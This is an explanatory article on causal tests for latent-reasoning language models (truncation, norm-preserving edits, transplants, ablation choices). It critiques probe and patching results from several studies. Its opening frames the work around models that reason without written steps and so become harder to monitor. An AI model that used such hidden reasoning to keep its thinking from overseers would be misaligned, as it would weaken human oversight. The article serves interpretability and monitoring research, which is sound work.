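# Causal tests on hidden-state sequences: truncation, norm-preserving edits and transplants

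## What is a hidden-state sequence, and why change it instead of only reading it?

A language model turns text into numbers, processes them in stages, and turns the result back into text. At each stage, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of the text. This vector is called a hidden state, and the hidden states for successive pieces of text form a hidden-state sequence. Anyone with access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) can pause a run, save these vectors, overwrite some of them and resume the run. If the answer changes, it depended at least partly on the overwritten vectors.

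Such tests matter most where a model leaves no words to read. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. A month before the Institute's report, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture.

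### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A token's position is its place in the text. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early model that much of this research still uses, and 4,096 in a typical model with 8 billion parameters.

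The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes two corrections and adds them:

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + feed-forward(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the hidden state at position t after layer l. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds therefore stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it, even if no later computation uses it.

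The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from every hidden state. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to sum the values at the same positions. Information therefore flows only forward, so position 5 can draw on position 2 but not the reverse.

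Because earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, the software caches them and computes only the newest position at each step. Later positions use the cached keys and values, not the hidden state itself, so overwriting the saved hidden state at position 5 has no effect if the old keys and values for position 5 are still in the cache.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, looks up its embedding, and repeats the process at the next position.

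### Coconut and CODI: feeding the state back

At each step of a written chain of thought, the model reduces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to one token chosen from tens of thousands, then starts the next position from that token's embedding. Latent reasoning models skip the step of choosing a token.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known of them, Coconut. A special token after the question opens a latent mode. From there on, the last-layer hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next, with no token in between. If the opening marker stands at position i, the inputs run

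e(x1), …, e(xi), h_i, h_(i+1), h_(i+2), …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and h is a last-layer state. A second special token closes the latent mode and the model answers in words. The states have already gone through the model's final normalisation, which keeps their size in check.

Training is the hard part, because nobody has examples of correct latent thoughts to imitate. Hao and colleagues start with ordinary written reasoning and replace it in stages. At stage k, k × c latent thoughts replace the first k written steps. The training loss covers only the remaining words, so the latent thoughts improve only insofar as they help the model predict what comes after. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, they set c to 2 and used three stages, which gives the usual six latent thoughts, and then dropped the rest of the written chain. The GPT-2 version reached 34.1%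 on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for the same model trained to answer at once and 42.9% with a written chain.

CODI arrives at the same kind of model by another road. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single network in two roles at the same time. As teacher it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student it gets the question, produces six latent thoughts and answers. The link between the two is one token, the colon in "The answer is:". At that token, and at every layer, an extra loss pulls the student's hidden state toward the teacher's:

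L_KD = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|, summed over the M layers

The gradient runs only to the student, so this term cannot make the teacher worse by pulling it towards the student. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's text; otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its hidden state would hold little of the reasoning. CODI on GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% of their written-reasoning baseline. CODI passes each state through a small two-layer network and a normalisation before feeding it back, so an experimenter can edit the vector before or after this processing, and the two edits are not equivalent.

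Coconut trains each thought to help later predictions, and CODI supervises one token that comes after all six thoughts. Neither loss specifies what any single thought should contain, so only a test can show whether thought 3, for example, holds step 3 of the solution.

A model that writes out its reasoning also has a hidden-state sequence, and a longer one. Coconut's written baseline used 25 tokens on an average GSM8K problem. In a written chain, a last-layer state affects later positions only through the token it selects, so an edit that leaves the token unchanged has no effect on them. In a latent reasoning model, the whole vector goes into the next position, including any edit made to it. States at lower layers reach later positions through attention in both kinds of model. People can also edit written reasoning by hand, which they can't do with six vectors. To compare the two kinds of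 model, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, cut each written rationale into at most six segments and treat the last-layer state at the end of each segment as the counterpart of a latent thought.

Much of the evidence on the three tests comes from Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who ran all of them in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with six latent thoughts, and tested them mainly on GSM8K. Without intervention, the Coconut versions scored between 42.1% and 50.4% on that benchmark, and the CODI versions between 58.9% and 62.1%. These research models are much less capable than frontier systems, but their advantage is that researchers can inspect every vector in them.

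### What a probe can and cannot establish

Word problems make awkward test cases, since nobody can say for certain which intermediate values a model ought to compute. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, use a cleaner task, which they take from earlier work on written reasoning. The model receives three whole numbers from 0 to 49 and must work through

s1 = x1

s2 = s1·x2 + 1 (modulo 50)

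s3 = s2·x3 + 1 (modulo 50)

"Modulo 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With inputs (3, 7, 4), s2 is 3·7 + 1 = 22. Then 22·4 + 1 = 89, so the answer s3 is 39. Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model on the task, with three layers and six latent thoughts. The task is useful because an experimenter can work out in advance what a successful edit should do. If an edit changes the model's s2 from 22 to 23, the answer should change to 43. Some edits should leave the answer unchanged. With x3 = 4, an s2 of 47 also gives 39, because the extra 25 is multiplied by 4 to make 100, which is a multiple of 50.

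The obvious first step is to look for 22 in the latent thoughts. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier or linear map trained to predict a value from a hidden state. Another is the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state to show which tokens score highest. Both work well on latent thoughts. Liang and Pan's logit lens gave the correct s2 an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six latent positions. Chang and colleagues fitted a linear map from latent thoughts to the hidden states at the ends of written reasoning steps. The mapped thoughts' cosine similarity to those states was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped thoughts. From this and similar results, they conclude that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

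The word "compressed" is fair, but a probe can't establish "faithful". A successful probe shows that the state contains enough information to recover 22, not that the later computation takes 22 from that state. The residual stream keeps old contents by default, so 22 could remain readable without being used. The answer position can also attend directly to the question, or to a different latent thought holding the same number. The probe's success may also come partly from its own training. A linear map in an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, enough to fit a thousand examples closely, so its score means little unless it is measured on problems outside the fitting set. In practice, s2 stays decodable at latent positions where it no longer affects the answer, and some striking patterns appear equally in control models that have no latent reasoning.

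### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

To find out whether a state matters, one has to change it. Li and colleagues put this in the causal notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Leaving out random sampling, a latent reasoning model with T thoughts is a set of equations:

h_t = f_t(x, h_1, …, h_(t−1)) for t = 1, …, T

y = g(x, h_1, …, h_T)

Here x is the question, h_t the t-th latent thought and y the answer. The intervention do(h_t ← v) replaces the equation for h_t with the vector v and leaves the question, the weights and all the other equations unchanged. In Li and colleagues' version, the model then recomputes the later thoughts from the altered one.

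Suppose someone only observes, collecting the runs in which a probe reads s2 = 28 and noting which answers follow. Those runs had different inputs from (3, 7, 4), and the inputs alone may explain the answers. Writing the state for 28 into the run on (3, 7, 4) removes that explanation, because the input has not changed. The equation for y also contains x, so the question can affect the answer directly, and changing the latent thoughts may truly have no effect.

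A state is necessary for an answer if the answer breaks when the state loses its proper content. It is sufficient if restoring that content in a run that had gone wrong brings the right answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither finding implies the other. In the arithmetic task, the run on (3, 7, 4) has s2 = 22 and the correct answer is 39. If we overwrite whatever carries s2 with its counterpart from the run on (3, 9, 4), where s2 is 28, and the model uses that state, the answer becomes 28·4 + 1 = 113, which is 13 mod 50. The state was therefore necessary for the correct answer. To test sufficiency, we can put the state for 22 into a run on (3, 9, 6), whose answer is 19. The result is 22·6 + 1 = 133, which is 33 mod 50. This is still not 39, because x3 is wrong as well. If the faulty run had been on (3, 9, 4), the same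 repair would have produced 39 and the state would have looked sufficient. Either verdict therefore holds for a particular pair of inputs, and the choice of pair is part of the experiment.

Li and colleagues test whether a latent thought is necessary by setting it to zero. They also test a form of sufficiency by stopping the latent computation early and asking the model for the answer.

### Measuring the effect

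Five measures recur in this literature, and they can disagree about the same edit.

Accuracy is the share of examples the model answers correctly, and a first report is often just accuracy before and after. The flip rate is the share of examples whose final answer changes, right or wrong:

flip rate = (number of examples with a different answer after the edit) / N

The change in accuracy can never exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero even when the flip rate is large. Suppose an edit changes 10 answers out of 100: four go from right to wrong, three from wrong to right, and three from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate is 10%, but accuracy falls by only one point.

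Both measures are blind to anything short of a changed answer. The log-probability shift is finer. For a chosen answer a, it is

Δ log p(a) = log p(a | after the edit) − log p(a | before the edit)

With natural logarithms, a shift of −0.7 roughly halves the probability of a, and +0.7 roughly doubles it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this measure barely changes once the probability is close to 1, and that it cannot distinguish an edit that favours a from one that favours a whole group of answers including a. They trust the logit difference most, which compares the right answer with a specific alternative. However, an edit that merely damages the model can shift the logit difference too.

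The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete output distributions P (before) and Q (after):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over all possible answers a

KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It measures the size of a change but not its direction. Li and colleagues use it to detect how far a change to one thought carries into later ones, averaging it over the tokens of the correct answer.

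Suppose that before an edit the model gives 39 a probability of 0.80 and 13 a probability of 0.15, with 0.05 spread over the rest. After the edit, 39 has 0.55, 13 has 0.40 and the rest still have 0.05. The model still answers 39, so accuracy is unchanged and this example does not count as a flip. But the log-probability shift is −0.37 for 39 and +0.98 for 13, and the KL divergence is 0.15. An experimenter who reported only flips would wrongly conclude that the state had no effect on the output.

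The last measure, the donor-match rate, applies only to transplants, where states saved from one run (the donor) replace those of another (the recipient). It is the share of all transplants after which the recipient gives the donor's answer, including transplants that changed nothing. Leaving those out would give a higher figure and support a different claim. The rate also needs to be compared with chance, since a recipient that guessed at random would match the donor one time in fifty on the arithmetic task and half the time on yes-or-no questions.

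### Where the three tests come from

Overwriting activations predates latent reasoning models. Heimersheim and Nanda call the general technique activation patching and list several other names that overlap with it. Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020, measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given internal component. Causal tracing, from Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on how GPT models store facts, adds random noise to the input embeddings and then restores individual hidden states to see which of them recover the correct answer. The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, copy a state from a run on one input into a run on another and compare the result with what a proposed algorithm would give after the same swap. The calculation above, in which 28 replaces 22 and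 the answer should become 13, is a small example of an interchange intervention.

The tests on latent thoughts adapt these older methods to a short sequence in which each state feeds into the next. Truncation at k keeps only the first k latent thoughts and then has the model answer. A norm-preserving edit rotates one vector slightly toward a chosen direction without changing its length. A transplant takes the entire sequence from a run on one question and puts it into a run on another, to see which question's answer the model gives.

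## What does cutting the sequence at position k measure?

Truncation is the simplest of the three tests to carry out, because it needs neither a replacement vector nor a second input. For a model with six latent thoughts, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a question with all six thoughts and record the answer.
2. Run it again on the same question, but let it produce only the first k thoughts.
3. Insert the end-of-thought marker, which closes the latent mode. When k is 0, this marker comes straight after the one that opens it.
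4. Let the model write its answer, always taking the most probable token so that chance plays no part.
5. Compare the two answers, then repeat for every k and every question in the test set.

Information flows only forward in these models, so the first k thoughts are the same in both runs. The model produced every vector in the shortened sequence when it ran on that question, so only the sequence's length is unusual.

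In the notation of the previous section, the answer after k thoughts is

y(k) = g(x, h_1, …, h_k)

and the full run gives y(6). Let F(k) be the flip rate between y(k) and y(6). Since the first k thoughts are present in both runs, F(k) measures what thoughts k + 1 to 6 add to them.

The idea comes from work on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written chain short at successive points and asked for an answer each time. If the answer stays the same however early the cut comes, the model did not need the rest of the text to reach it, and the text may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. However, a chain cut off in the middle is still ordinary text, and language models are trained on plenty of unfinished text, whereas a latent reasoning model may never have had to answer after two thoughts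 instead of six.

### Tail, head and single thoughts

Truncation drops the tail of the sequence. Dropping the head and removing one thought from the middle are different experiments, though people sometimes describe truncation results as if they came from one of those.

An experimenter who drops the head of the sequence, such as thoughts 1 to 3, has to keep thoughts 4 to 6 frozen as they were in the full run. If the model recomputes them, the first one it produces will be thought 1 again, because thought 1 is whatever the model computes from the question when no other thought precedes it. Even when frozen, thoughts 4 to 6 may contain copies of what the experimenter meant to delete, because the model computed them with thoughts 1 to 3 as input.

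Removing a single thought leaves a gap between the thoughts before and after it. The experimenter has to fill the gap, usually with a vector of zeros, and decide whether the later thoughts should adapt to the change.

The three experiments can give different results for the same model. Suppose thought 2 holds an intermediate result, thought 4 holds a copy of it, and the model can answer from either. Blanking out only thought 2 while thought 4 stays frozen doesn't change the answer, nor does blanking out only thought 4, or dropping the first three thoughts and keeping the rest frozen. Truncating after thought 1 removes both copies, so the model can no longer answer correctly, while truncating after thought 2 leaves the answer intact. The truncation curve therefore attributes the whole effect to thought 2 and none to thought 4, although the two are interchangeable. F(k−1) − F(k) measures what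 thought k adds when only earlier thoughts accompany it, so a thought that repeats an earlier one will seem to add nothing.

### Are the first thoughts critical?

Chang and colleagues report two points on this curve. Removing all six latent thoughts flips 10.7% of answers and lowers the log-probability of the target answer by 0.15. Keeping only the first thought still flips 8.7% and lowers the log-probability by 0.12. They conclude that early thoughts are critical to the outcome.

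The two numbers don't show that. If all six thoughts contributed equally, each would account for 10.7 / 6 = 1.8 points. The first accounts for 10.7 − 8.7 = 2.0 points, and the other five account for the remaining 8.7, an average of 1.7 each. The log-probabilities are similar, with the first thought recovering 0.03 of the 0.15, or a fifth, where an equal share would be a sixth. Chang and colleagues do not state which model, which dataset or how many examples they used for these figures. If they used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, the difference between 2.0 points and an equal share would be about three problems.

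Chang and colleagues give the values for k = 2 to 5 only as a graph, and describe the flip rate F as falling as more of the initial thoughts stay in place. F would also fall if the thoughts had equal shares, in a straight line through 8.9, 7.1, 5.4, 3.6 and 1.8 to 0 as k goes from 1 to 6. The claim about early thoughts requires the curve to drop steeply near the start and then flatten. The table rules out a steep drop at the first thought but not at the second, which they single out elsewhere as a "causal hub". An F(2) of about 3%, for example, would mean that the second thought accounts for almost 6 points, while an F(2) of about 7% would mean that it has roughly an equal share.

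Removing all the latent thoughts changes only 10.7% of the model's answers. Accuracy can't fall by more than this flip rate. The Qwen3-8B version of Coconut scored 50.4% on GSM8K with six thoughts, so if the same flip rate applies to it, it would still score at least 39.7% with none.

### How many thoughts does a model need?

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports a fuller set of truncation results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI on two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and cut the sequence of six thoughts at every k from 0 to 5. They used three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems and has the same test set as GSM8K. The other two contain logic puzzles about made-up categories, with rules such as "every wumpus is a kerpus". PrOntoQA asks whether a statement about a named individual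 is true or false. ProsQA asks which of two categories the individual belongs to, and its puzzles have more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer.

For each question they record two numbers. The first match is the smallest k at which the answer agrees with the answer from the full run. The stable match is the smallest k from which the answer agrees and never changes again. Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with a problem about a man who draws 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, each holding 5 litres. The correct total is 55. With 0 to 6 thoughts, the model answers

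85, 85, 55, 165, 55, 55, 55

so the first match comes at 2 and the stable match at 4.

Stable match is the safer measure, because a first match can happen by luck. If a model guessed at random on a two-option question at every cut, its first match would come after 16% of the thoughts on average, which would make it look as if the model barely needs them. Its stable match would come after 84% on average, because long runs of lucky guesses are rare.

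The table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the full reasoning. For the models that reason in words, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole written steps instead of latent thoughts.

| Base model | Dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
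| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent reasoning models need almost none of their thoughts, while models that write out their reasoning need 47% to 98% of their steps. Luck can't explain stable matches after so few thoughts. Always giving the same answer can't explain them either, because most of the latent reasoning models score well above 90% at full length and must therefore score about as well with no thoughts.

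This challenges Hao and colleagues' well-known proposal that a latent thought in Coconut can hold several branches of a search at once, so that the model explores a puzzle's possible paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut model gives the same ProsQA answers without any latent thoughts. It may still search in the thoughts when they are available, or search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need to search in the thoughts to get the answer.

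On arithmetic, the thoughts do matter. The GPT-2 version of Coconut needs about four of its six thoughts on average, and the Llama version needs between one and two. The number varies widely between problems. For the Llama version, the mean is 22.5% of the thoughts with a standard deviation of 32.5 points, so many problems need no thoughts and some need most of them.

The first-match figures can also be compared with Chang and colleagues' result. If a question's first match is above 0, its answer flips when all the thoughts are removed. No first match can exceed 100% of the thoughts, so the average first match is a lower limit on F(0). On GSM8k-Aug, that average runs from 19.5% for the Llama version of Coconut to 54.4% for the GPT-2 version. Even the lowest average is nearly twice the 10.7% that Chang and colleagues found. Their models are larger, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and may solve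 more problems without the thoughts. The two sets of figures may also cover different kinds of questions.

The gap between written and latent reasoning in the table may come partly from the format of the written steps. In GSM8k-Aug, the last written step normally contains the answer, as in "600 − 240 = 360". Cutting that step deletes the answer, and the model then has to compute it without writing the step, which it was never trained to do. A figure near 100% for written reasoning is therefore close to what the format alone would produce. In latent reasoning, no single thought has to contain the final answer.

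### Better training or more computation?

If Coconut's high score on ProsQA doesn't depend on its latent thoughts, something else must explain it. With GPT-2 Small as the base, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut model got 98.0% of ProsQA questions right, compared with 76.0% for a model they trained to answer at once and 74.2% for one that wrote out its reasoning. The 22-point gap between Coconut and the direct-answer model may not come from latent thoughts, because Coconut was also trained on written solutions and the direct-answer model was not. Coconut's training also included more passes over the data than that of the model that reasons in words.

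To separate the two explanations, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single networks that can answer in three modes: directly, after latent thoughts, or after written reasoning. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three modes,

L = L_latent + L_written + L_direct

and the CODI versions add their usual distillation term. Special tokens select the mode. In direct mode, the marker that normally closes the reasoning comes right after the question. All three modes share the same weights and the same training data, so any difference in accuracy between direct and latent mode comes from what happens at answer time. Direct mode resembles truncation at 0, with the advantage that the model has practised it.

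| Three-mode model | GSM8k-Aug: direct | latent | written | ProsQA: direct | latent | written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

On ProsQA, using latent thoughts changes accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. On PrOntoQA, the two modes differ by at most 0.3 points. The GPT-2 Coconut model scores 94.2% on ProsQA in direct mode, against 76.0% for a separate model trained only to answer directly. Training on the reasoning produced this gain, and the model keeps it when it answers directly. Together with the truncation results, these scores show fairly conclusively that using latent thoughts adds little accuracy on the logic puzzles.

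The arithmetic columns are harder to interpret because joint training damaged the latent mode on arithmetic. Coconut on GPT-2 scores 33.1% when trained only on latent reasoning and 22.1% in the three-mode network. CODI on Llama falls from 56.0% to 33.7%. Latent thoughts in the three-mode networks also add almost nothing on arithmetic, except in the GPT-2 version of CODI, which gains 5.9 points. But these thoughts are evidently worse than those of the original model, so their small contribution is weak evidence of what the original's thoughts do. Truncating the original model gives better evidence here because it leaves the weights unchanged.

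### Sequences shorter than any in training

A weakness of truncation is that the model may be bad at answering early simply because it has never had to. How serious this is depends on the training method.

CODI always trains with six thoughts, so any k below 6 gives a sequence length it was not trained on. Coconut's staged training includes some shorter sequences. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 version for arithmetic, the model trains for three passes over the data with two thoughts, three with four, and most of the remaining schedule with six. It never trains with one, three or five. In the early stages, the thoughts are followed by the rest of the written solution instead of the answer. A Coconut model cut off after two thoughts might therefore write out the missing steps. Those words would replace the computation that the cut was supposed to remove, and the flip rate would be too low.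 An experimenter can check for this by reading the outputs, or prevent it by forcing the first words of the answer.

Unfamiliar length mostly changes answers rather than preserving them, and these changes have nothing to do with lost reasoning. An unchanged answer is therefore easier to interpret than a changed one. If the answer stays the same after the cut, the model didn't need the missing thoughts, and the unfamiliar length strengthens that evidence. If the answer changes, the missing thoughts may have carried something necessary, or the model may have handled the early stop badly.

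In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the number of latent thoughts, down to zero, in four kinds of model (Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR). SIM-CoT adds a loss that makes each thought decodable into a written step. CoLaR trains its thoughts to match averages over groups of consecutive tokens from a written solution, and is the only one of the four trained without a fixed number of thoughts. On ProsQA, changing the number of thoughts hardly affected accuracy except in CoLaR. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more thoughts for all four.

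With no latent thoughts, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B still solved about 30% of the GSM8K problems. Cui and colleagues treat this as a sign of shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the base model can solve that many problems without intermediate steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 30.1% from the same base model when they trained it to answer directly, and 56.0% from CODI with all six thoughts. On these figures, the latent thoughts account for roughly 26 of CODI's 56 percentage points.

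CoLaR fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about 50%, which is chance, on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues infer that it relies heavily on its thoughts, and they credit its stronger supervision, which ties each thought to particular pieces of the written solution during training. They may be right, but a score near zero on GSM8K is worse than an ordinary model gets by answering immediately. Some of the collapse probably happened because CoLaR never learned to answer without thoughts, and not only because it lost the information in them. Supervision can't fully explain the result either, because SIM-CoT also has strong supervision and its ProsQA accuracy stayed flat.

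Training a model to answer at every length would remove the ambiguity, but it would also change the model, as the three-mode networks show. Truncating the retrained model would therefore measure something slightly different from truncating the original.

### A curve that can only rise

Li and colleagues use truncation to find out when the correct answer first appears. They cut Coconut and CODI models after each thought from 1 to 6 and decoded an answer from the last remaining state. The base models were GPT-2, a Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen3 with 4 billion. The test sets were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which has 1,221 multiple-choice questions with five options each. For question i, they define

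k_i = the smallest k at which the model gives the correct answer

S(k) = the share of questions with k_i ≤ k

On CommonsenseQA, S(k) climbs quickly over the first few thoughts and then levels off. On GSM8K, it often keeps climbing through the later thoughts, in several cases up to the sixth. Li and colleagues interpret the GSM8K curves to mean that additional latent computation can make more problems solvable. Curves for stronger base models start higher and level off sooner. Neither Coconut nor CODI has a characteristic curve shape.

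The trouble is that S(k) cannot fall, because once a question has counted as solved it stays solved, even if the model gets it wrong at every later cut. In the problem about the pails, S counts the question as solved from k = 2, although the model wrongly answers 165 at k = 3. The question would still count as solved if the model had also answered 165 at k = 4, 5 and 6.

Pure guessing shows how much this can inflate the curve. If a model guesses independently at each cut on a five-option question, the chance of at least one correct answer in the first k attempts is

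S(k) = 1 − (4/5)^k

which gives 20%, 36%, 49%, 59%, 67% and 74% for k from 1 to 6. The model's accuracy is 20% throughout. Yet the curve rises steeply, then flattens, and ends at 74%, which is roughly the shape that Li and colleagues describe for CommonsenseQA. Their models are certainly not guessing afresh at each cut, since successive answers from the same model on the same question tend to agree. But any wavering between options pushes S up, and the curve alone cannot reveal how much of its rise comes from wavering and how much from progress.

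A model can also guess correctly on GSM8K, even though a random guess would almost never match an open-ended number. When the models Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested got an arithmetic problem wrong, the correct answer was among their ten most probable tokens in 46.5% to 56.0% of cases. A model whose probability is spread over a few plausible numbers has a fair chance of producing the correct one at some cut, and S will then count the problem as solved for good.

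Plain accuracy at each k avoids the problem because it falls when answers get worse. S(6) minus accuracy at k = 6 is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at some earlier cut but gets wrong at full length. If that share is large, most of the rise in S comes from answers switching between right and wrong as k changes.

The curves also start at k = 1, with no point for zero thoughts. A high S(1) could mean that the first thought helps a lot, or equally that the model would have been right without any thoughts. Stronger base models start higher, which fits the second explanation well.

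### When an early answer still depends on later thoughts

Li and colleagues warn that, even without these problems, a model that reliably gives the right answer after two thoughts may still use thoughts 3 to 6 in the full run. They distinguish the point at which an answer becomes available from the point at which it becomes stable, and suggest that late thoughts may consolidate an answer the model could already have given.

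In the pails example, the model answers 55 after two thoughts, 165 after three, and 55 again after four. The third thought makes the answer wrong and the fourth corrects it. Stopping after two thoughts removes both, so neither seems to matter. But in the full run, later positions can attend to the third thought, and the right answer may well depend on the fourth. Truncation tests whether the model needs the fourth thought when everything from the third onward is missing. To test whether the model needs it when the third is present, an experimenter has to overwrite the fourth thought's state and leave the rest of the sequence in place.

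## When one state is overwritten, what should replace it, and what should be recomputed?

Unlike truncation, overwriting a state in the middle of a sequence requires the experimenter to choose a replacement vector, because the model needs a vector at every position. The experimenter must also decide whether to recompute the later states from the new vector or keep them from the original run. If one laboratory replaced thought 4 with zeros and recomputed the later states, while another replaced it with an average and kept the original later states, they could disagree about whether thought 4 matters, even if they used the same model and questions.

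### What each replacement value tests

Seven replacement values are in common use.

| Replacement for h_t | Question it answers | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Does the answer survive a blank vector here? | Nothing from h_t |
| Overall mean | Does the answer need more than what all thoughts have in common? | Whatever all thoughts share |
| Mean for that step | Does the answer need anything specific to this question? | Whatever thought t shares across questions |
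| h_t plus noise | How exact does the state have to be? | Most of h_t, if the noise is small |
| Random vector | How much does an arbitrary disturbance change? | Nothing, except the length if the experimenter matches it |
| State from another input | Does the answer depend on which question the state came from? | A realistic state with the wrong content |
| Fitted constant | How well could the model do without this information? | Nothing about the question |

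*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a model to treat zero as neutral. In the arithmetic task, if the model reads a vector of zeros as s2 = 0, then with x3 = 4 it would output 0·4 + 1 = 1 instead of 39. The change would come partly from giving the model a wrong value, not only from removing the right one.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into a condition that never arose in training. The paper calls an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, means and states from randomly drawn inputs meet this condition, but a noisy copy of h_t does not, because it still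 carries information about the question.

All total ablations delete the same information, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output when a constant a replaces the state, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant with the lowest average loss, a*, is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No total ablation can have a lower average loss, because drawing the replacement at random, independently of x, only averages the losses of constants that are each at least as bad as a*.

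They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under a* was 11.1% of the loss under zeros, 17.7% of the loss under states from other inputs and 33.0% of the loss under the mean. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing did not come from lost information. These percentages may not apply to latent thoughts, because the components were attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and feed-forward blocks. The inequality still applies, including when the loss is the flip rate. If several total ablations give different flip rates, each is an upper limit on the flip rate caused by the lost information, and the lowest is the most informative.

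### From noise to realistic replacements

The same problem arises in causal tracing, which restores individual states after noise has corrupted the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the input: adding strong random noise to the embeddings of a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower", and replacing the phrase with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model looks up facts, but the peak was hardly visible when the phrase was replaced. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

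Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms. On the sentences about Mary and John, the attention heads that copy out the answer normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that guide this choice, the correct answer recovered fully after a name swap but only by about half after noise. They recommended swaps that keep the input realistic. Noise did not always exaggerate effects, however, since swaps gave sharper results on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

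Later work has found similar problems with other replacement values. Zeros are not always the most disruptive choice. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit, a small subset of components thought to perform the task, and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros made the circuit look better here because they also removed components that had been counteracting the prediction.

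The choice of replacement can also create a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when the replacements came from other inputs, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. With mean replacement, the difference was significant in no model, and with zeros it disappeared or, in two models, reversed.

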